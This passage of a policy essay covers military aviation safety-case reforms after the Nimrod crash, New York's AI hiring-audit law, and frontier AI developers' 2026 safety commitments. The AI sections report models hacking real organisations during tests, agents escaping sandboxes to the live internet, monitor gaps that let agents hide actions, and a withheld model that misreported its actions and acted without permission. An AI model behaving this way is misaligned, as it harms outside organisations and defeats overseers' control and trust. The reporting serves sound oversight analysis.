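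### A new regulator and named duty holders

In December 2009, the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave praised the speed and thoroughness of its response. According to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009), Ainsworth announced a new military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness and to its relationship with industry.

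The Military Aviation Authority opened in 2010. It writes the rules for military aircraft and audits the people who operate them. This made it harder for a project team to be the only judge of its own safety case. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which describes itself in its *DSA annual assurance report April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) as an independent regulator and investigator under a charter from the defence secretary. Its inspectors are independent of the commanders they inspect, but they still work for the same ministry.

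The second reform made named officers, called aviation duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from a group of aircraft. Three organisations had shared the work on the Nimrod, and each could assume that another had checked it. A duty holder cannot easily do that, because there is no other signature to rely on. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's study of American employers gives some reason to expect this to help, since it found that formal commitments worked better where somebody was responsible for them.

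Making an officer accountable for a danger helps only if the officer can reduce it. The Ministry of Defence (2026) says in its September safety operating model that duty holding should align accountability for risk with authority and resources. An officer in charge of an air base can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft fly, but cannot raise engineers' pay or buy a new fleet. The Defence Safety Authority warned in its 2023/24 report that corporate risks, which belong to the organisation as a whole, might challenge otherwise effective duty holding. If that happens, the ministry will be able to blame a named person but will have little more control over the danger.

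The 2026 model also limits the title of executive duty holder to people formally appointed to a specific activity, and describes duty holding as something commanders can apply to high-risk work. This seems sensible, because naming a duty holder for every office and car park would reduce the role to paperwork.

### Shorter cases, written by their users

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" and write them itself. He thought the old name encouraged people to assume an aircraft was safe and try to prove it, when the purpose was to manage risk. His six principles were that a case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate and easy to understand, and should contain few documents. Aircrew and maintenance staff were more likely to read a short case and notice if it did not describe their aircraft.

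The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* uses the old one, though it adopts much of the thinking behind the change. It makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing risks. It also explains why military aircraft need a single case covering the whole operation. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each make the safety argument for their own part, because airliners fly in stable and well-understood conditions, which military aircraft often do not. The Nimrod began as a maritime patrol aircraft and ended up refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, a change that nobody would see by examining only its original design.

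The manual acknowledges that little had changed in practice. The authority's audits had found that safety cases were poorly defined and therefore poorly understood, especially while the ministry was buying new equipment. The teams that buy and support equipment often still led the work and tended to concentrate on the equipment itself. Many safety cases were stores of evidence with no argument to connect it, the fault Kelly had noticed before XV230 crashed. The manual links this to Haddon-Cave's complaint about "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper".

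The authority responded by commissioning a study from Niteworks, a partnership of the ministry, industry and universities, which reported in October 2016. Niteworks recommended that the rules should define a safety case as an argument that takes account of how the military will use the aircraft, and that safety requirements should influence what the ministry buys. The authority accepted the recommendations and put them into its rules where it thought appropriate.

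Six years after the authority opened, its own research was still dealing with several of the problems Haddon-Cave had described, which is discouraging. But the regulator was finding and publishing such problems, which nobody had done effectively for the Nimrod. Attention to safety also came late, and according to the manual, fixing problems once an aircraft is in service often means restricting how crews can use it. These restrictions are a better sign than the paperwork, because they show that some safety concerns did change how aircraft flew.

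Haddon-Cave was more favourable. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, he praised the authority's early work, though he had proposed the body himself and it had opened only three years earlier. His lessons also spread beyond aviation. *Safety cases*, by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes an appendix for inspectors on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod case.

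### What later accidents revealed

The first fatal accidents after the reforms involved the Red Arrows, the RAF's aerobatic team, which flies Hawk jets. In August 2011, a pilot died after the forces of a tight turn, not very different from the usual one, left him only partly conscious. *HAWK, vicinity Bournemouth, UK 2011* reports that the inquiry looked beyond the pilot and found a range of organisational failures in managing risk. The new authority had existed for little more than a year, so the accident reflects what it inherited more than what it had achieved.

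In November 2011, Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham was preparing to fly another Hawk, XX177, when his ejection seat fired on the ground. The main parachute did not open, and he died. The director general of the Military Aviation Authority convened the inquiry, according to the minister's statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2014).

A safety pin in the seat's handle should have stopped the seat from firing. AIN's *Martin-Baker Criticized By Red Arrows Accident Inquest* (2014) reports that it didn't because Cunningham had fitted a strap incorrectly before an earlier flight. Somebody who only looked for the pin would have seen it in place. As in the depot's pump test with the valve shut, an honest check could be reassuring without showing whether the equipment would work. The coroner cleared Cunningham of blame but criticised both the RAF and Martin-Baker, which made the seat.

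Martin-Baker later pleaded guilty to a safety offence. It admitted failing to do what was reasonably practicable to protect people from the risk that the main parachute would not open in an ejection at low speed or from a stationary aircraft (Carr, 2018, *R v Martin Baker*).

The accident exposes a difficulty with in-house safety cases. The pilots and ground crew knew how people strapped themselves in, but Martin-Baker knew far more about how its parachute could fail. Neither could have written a complete assessment of the seat alone. After the Nimrod crash, the ministry had good reason to stop leaving its thinking to contractors, but it still needed them to share what they knew.

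A third Hawk, XX204, crashed in 2018, killing Corporal Jonathan Bayliss, an engineer who was flying as a passenger. The inquiry, published by the Defence Safety Authority (2019), recommended among other things that the training simulator reproduce how a Hawk flies with the smoke pod that the Red Arrows carry for displays. Two years later, the coroner found that the RAF still had no such simulator, although work on it was under way. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Jonathan Bayliss Prevention of future deaths report* (2021), the coroner warned that the aerobatic version might soon be the only Hawk of its type in RAF service. Pilots could therefore keep practising in a simulator that behaved differently from the aircraft.

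This is a small example of policy-practice decoupling in the system that is supposed to correct it. An inquiry can reach the right conclusion and the RAF can agree with it, but pilots don't benefit until somebody builds the simulator. The delay may have had ordinary causes, since simulators take time to design and buy. The ministry accepted many recommendations in 2009, but the number delivered or overdue would be a more useful measure of the reforms.

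### The Defence Safety Authority's recent reports

The authority's annual reports cover all of defence, including ships, vehicles and explosives, and give no simple measure of how well aviation safety cases work. In September 2022, the Defence Safety Authority (2022) listed what still needed to be in place for new equipment, including safety case assessments before trials and operation, accountable people with clear roles, and evidence at each stage of development. These are basic requirements, which a regulator would have little reason to stress if everyone already met them.

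The death count is more encouraging. There were three safety-related deaths across defence in 2023/24, down from nine the year before. But with numbers this small, the fall could be due to chance. If the risk had stayed the same and the deaths were independent, 12 deaths would split at least as unevenly as nine and three about 15 per cent of the time. A single accident can also kill several people, as the loss of XV230 did, so one good year is even weaker evidence that the risk has fallen.

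The Defence Safety Authority's latest report, *DSA annual assurance report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), came out on 27 August 2026. In its foreword, the authority's director general, Air Marshal Alan Gillespie, writes that deaths remain lower than in previous years but warns against complacency and overconfidence. The warning is apt because 30 years without a disaster had made the people assessing the Nimrod complacent.

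A shortage of competent staff may threaten the reforms more than any fault in the rules. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2022 to March 2023* (2023) listed its two greatest concerns as too few suitably qualified and experienced people and weaknesses in how defence governed safety. The previous year's report had warned that competition from private employers would make recruitment difficult. A duty holder who cannot find an experienced engineer to examine a safety case may have to give the job to a junior one, as the Nimrod project team did.

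## Are frontier AI developers' safety commitments becoming real practice?

British military aircraft have had compulsory safety cases since 2002, but developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have barely begun to write them. The laws on these developers' safety work are either very recent or not yet in effect. New York City's Local Law 144, a narrower AI rule, has been in force long enough to study. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to assess job applicants have had to commission a yearly independent audit of how applicants of different races and sexes fare, publish it, and tell applicants about the software.

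About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for these documents as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that, of the 391 employers checked, 18 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit and 13 (about 3 per cent) had posted a notice.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. Two employers using the same program can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer that has published nothing may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may have done an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".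 Policy-practice decoupling is very hard to diagnose when outsiders don't know whom the policy covers.

Employers also had a reason not to publish a bad audit, since it might give evidence to people suing them for discrimination. Such a lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine for one violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The city department in charge relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none.

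New York's State Comptroller later reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025, the Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, though these were the employers it most needed to find. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the audits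 that the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

### What the published audits measured

Employers that did publish an audit often learned little about discrimination from it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, 116 in 44 reports. The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the audits in the earlier study reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private.

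Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women state their sex on an application form, and the software selects 100 of the men and 90 of the women. The audit reports a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants, half of them men, leave the question blank, and the software selects 60 of these men and 30 of these women. Across all 600 applicants, the ratio is

$$\frac{120/300}{160/300} = 0.75$$

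Gerchick and colleagues found that accounting for applicants like these could bring many of the audited tools below 0.8. They also criticise measures that do not reflect how employers use the software. When the software scores applicants, the measure set by law is the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 2 per cent could do well on this measure and still interview hardly any women.

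The law also does not require an employer to stop using software with a bad ratio. An employer can therefore comply fully with this law and go on discriminating, although other laws still forbid it.

So the city seems to have ended up with both gaps. Many employers published nothing, some probably breaking the law, and those that complied often produced weak evidence about bias. Frontier AI developers have similar discretion because they usually decide for themselves how dangerous a model is, and therefore which of their own safety rules apply to it.

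### What is law and what is a promise

Most of what frontier developers say about safety is still voluntary. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Status | Commitment | Content |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| In force | EU AI Act | General-purpose models carry legal duties, which the European Commission has had power to enforce since August 2026 |
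| To come | New York's RAISE Act | Safety and reporting requirements from January 2027 |
| To come | Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 |
| Voluntary | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards before the company releases, or in some cases develops, a dangerous model |
| Voluntary | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Protections and public reporting against catastrophic risks |
| Voluntary | OpenAI's safety case guidelines | Safety documentation before frontier training continues |

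The RAISE Act covers developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to GLACIS (2026), which sells compliance services. That excludes small firms.

OpenAI publishes separate documents for its legal duties and its wider promises. In May 2026 it introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, and described its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Presumably it could drop one of those extra practices without breaking either law. The processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models, and to some models in internal use if the risk is that they escape human oversight. Much of the trouble in 2026 happened earlier, while developers were training and testing their models.

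*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that frontier AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about this use "nascent".

OpenAI went further on 28 September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that a safety case for AI could yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

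The guidelines cover how to train a model to behave, how to contain it and how to monitor it. They include keeping tamper-proof records of what a model does, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The article notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside the company or their public release.

The proposals on management may matter more. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, training would stop automatically.

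This would be stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company's leaders can reject an internal safety group's recommendations. Like the RAF's duty holders, the managers could not easily claim that someone else was responsible for the danger. But a research manager whose bonus also depends on a better model would have more reason to sign than to refuse, unless the reviews give safety substantial weight.

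Only seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced, and said that every model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the new documents contain a compelling argument or are closer to what Kelly found in other industries, a pile of evidence titled "Safety Case".

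### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions defined capability levels and the protections each level needed, and required a pause if Anthropic could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The new version contains no such pledge.

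Anthropic gave two main reasons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company argued that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers match them. A company that paused alone might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. It turned some demanding protections, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

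Anthropic thus removed a possible gap between rule and practice by changing the rule, as the depot could by writing "three minutes" on its test sheet. But Anthropic's reason, unlike the depot's, partly concerns the rule's goal. If careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, a pause may do little to make the world safer, and the pledge would have been a poor means to its end. However, this argument is not evidence that the models turned out less dangerous than Anthropic expected. A company could also use it to justify skipping almost any expensive precaution that a rival had not taken.

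Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, headed *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him that the policy was binding, contrasted it with vaguer promises, and told him to hold the company to it.

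A defence with the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The old version had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was firm.

Both accounts can be true. A written policy can contain an escape clause that the people promoting it rarely mention, and most readers will rely on what those people say. The critics' complaint is strongest when it is about this difference between the policy's text and its promotion. It is weaker as evidence that Anthropic's work became less safe in February, because GovAI reports that the company did not lower any protection it already had.

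Anthropic has also delayed work without the pledge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that later in the year the company put off the initial training of new advanced models for six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But the pledge had given outsiders a published condition under which Anthropic was supposed to stop, so they could in principle have checked whether it did. When the company delays work for its own reasons, outsiders have no such condition to check its conduct against.

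### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers test whether a model can break into computer systems to learn which safeguards it needs. In 2026, some of these tests led to real break-ins. In July, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, affecting three companies. Anthropic had configured the evaluations wrongly, so models that should have been isolated could reach outside systems.

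These tests caused the kind of harm they were supposed to help prevent. Some of the danger is hard to avoid, because a test of hacking ability needs a capable model and a fairly realistic target, which makes a mistake in the set-up matter much more than a mistake in a written exam.

This looks like means-ends decoupling, but the wrong configuration could also have come from a gap between policy and practice. If the procedure told staff to confirm that the model was isolated and nobody did, the gap was between policy and practice, and a supervisor with a checklist might have prevented the harm. If staff followed a procedure that assumed the model was isolated, this was means-ends decoupling, and stricter enforcement would not have helped.

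OpenAI's later changes suggest it thought its procedure was also at fault. It concluded that it should not rely on a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, alone to contain a capable model. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model can operate other software. An inspector could verify these changes to equipment and daily work without reading a safety case.

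Another incident is a clearer case of policy-practice decoupling. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat. If graders reward or punish this reasoning, the model may learn to keep its intentions out of it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore tell developers to hide the reasoning from automated graders, but OpenAI accidentally let graders see it during training. OpenAI investigated the consequences, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with its analysis. Staff failed to follow a sensible practice that they apparently believed in, and nothing here suggests that anyone was pretending to follow it.

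### When a procedure stopped the work

OpenAI stopped work several times in the second half of 2026, which is better evidence of real change than a new document.

The clearest link between practice and an existing rule came in August 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had stated that if a model under development reached a "Critical" level of capability, the company would require safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. Recoupling would look like this, with a rule written more than a year earlier now limiting what researchers could do.

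OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The stricter security caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

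The attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks before. OpenAI said it was not responding to that incident alone, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the framework would have stopped the work if the attack had not happened. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, parts of which dated from 2023. If the new version sets a higher threshold, another model like Astra might not trigger a pause.

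In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents (models that can carry out a series of actions on their own) try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the faults and restarted training on 1 October.

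Rae and Alexander would have less reason to call this exercise probatively blind, since it revealed a serious weakness and led to repairs. But 11 days is a short time to repair systems that agents had just escaped from, and OpenAI concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. A more capable agent might still find a route that is harder to exploit.

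In late September, before that training restarted, OpenAI also announced that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released at the beginning of the month. The company described this as separate from the pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without permission or used outside services when this might be unsafe.

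A developer that discards a finished model after its own tests deserves some credit. The tests measured behaviour relevant to the danger and the result changed a commercial plan, whereas an accepted safety case on an oil platform rarely leads anyone to shut the platform down.

How much OpenAI gave up by making this decision is less clear. The version already on sale was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated it as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. The company's November account presented it as an example of waiting until a model met its safety standards. Both explanations are plausible, because a model that lies about its work is unsafe and also a poor product. They could be told apart only if OpenAI withheld a model that customers badly wanted. The August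 pause is slightly better evidence on this point, because it delayed work on a model that OpenAI later sold.

### Is AI an opaque field?

Wijen expected strict, uniform rules in opaque fields to hinder the goals they were meant to achieve. In frontier AI, practices, causes and results are all hard for outsiders to see, though some are harder than others.

Outsiders have trouble seeing what AI developers do mainly because the developers keep it private. An AI company can record far more of an agent's activity than an oil company can record of a technician's work, and an auditor could use those records to see every command the agent issued. A cocoa buyer has no comparable record of what happened on a remote farm. Access is therefore a large part of the problem for AI, and a regulator or a contract could improve it.

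Causes are harder to identify. A developer may know that a model deceives its users more often than the previous one without knowing which part of its training was responsible. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, so a good result may show only how a model behaves during a test. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track this recognition for that reason. Outcomes can be measured only in part. Small incidents are now common enough to count, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The catastrophic outcomes that the frameworks are mainly for have not happened, so they cannot be counted.

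A proposal OpenAI made shortly before 1 December illustrates the risk of a uniform rule in such a field. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman want common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set limit. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next words in a text.

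A single number is easy to enforce, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could keep its perplexity within the limit and still make a model much more capable by other means. The rule would then have lost much of its purpose, as happened when the aid organisation counted toilets. The other tests in the proposal might prevent this if they cover reasoning well. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but they come from internal code and nobody else can verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

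Long lists of safeguards are also weak because a team can work through every item and miss a danger that nobody has listed. Mowshowitz worries about this in OpenAI's guidelines, which list risks, though he thinks using them fully would greatly improve on current practice. He would also like an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because blocked attempts are more frequent than successful ones and a developer could learn from them before anyone is harmed.

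Rules can still be useful here. A ban on live internet access during training is uniform and crude, and it probably prevents some useful research, but complying with it comes close to achieving its goal, as with a guard on a blade. Wijen's argument applies more strongly to rules that try to define how capable or how well-behaved a model is.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Outside evaluators saw more in 2026 than they had before, though mostly on terms that the developers accepted. In February and March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start to operate outside the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to its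 conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot know whether a blacked-out passage contains a trade secret or the main finding.

A closer inspection took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

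They found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents act with all of their user's permissions. Reading OpenAI's published frameworks would not have revealed either weakness. A safety case that cited the monitoring system as evidence would have overstated what the system could detect.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. Some secrecy is legitimate, because describing an unfixed weakness would help an attacker and evaluators might take proprietary knowledge to a rival. But a company that controls both access and publication can also discourage criticism, since an evaluator who offends it may not be invited back. METR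 and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI has since proposed rules for longer audits that are not tied to a particular release. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), auditors of a safety case would ask whether real data support the company's claims and whether the company met its stated conditions at every stage. These two questions roughly distinguish a means-ends gap from a policy-practice gap. The auditors would also examine whether training gives a model reasons to deceive, and could investigate serious incidents. In September, OpenAI was still discussing pilot projects with several organisations.

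The parties would agree the scope of each audit in advance, and access would take account of the company's intellectual property. This is normal in commercial auditing and helps the auditor prepare, but it also means that an auditor hired to check one safety measurement may have no right to look for hazards elsewhere. New York's hiring law gives another reason for caution, because independent auditors did the work it required and often still could not show whether the hiring software was fair.

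Evaluators also need to return to check developers' fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but neither had verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. The most direct check would be to let the same two researchers back into the building to try the same exploits again.
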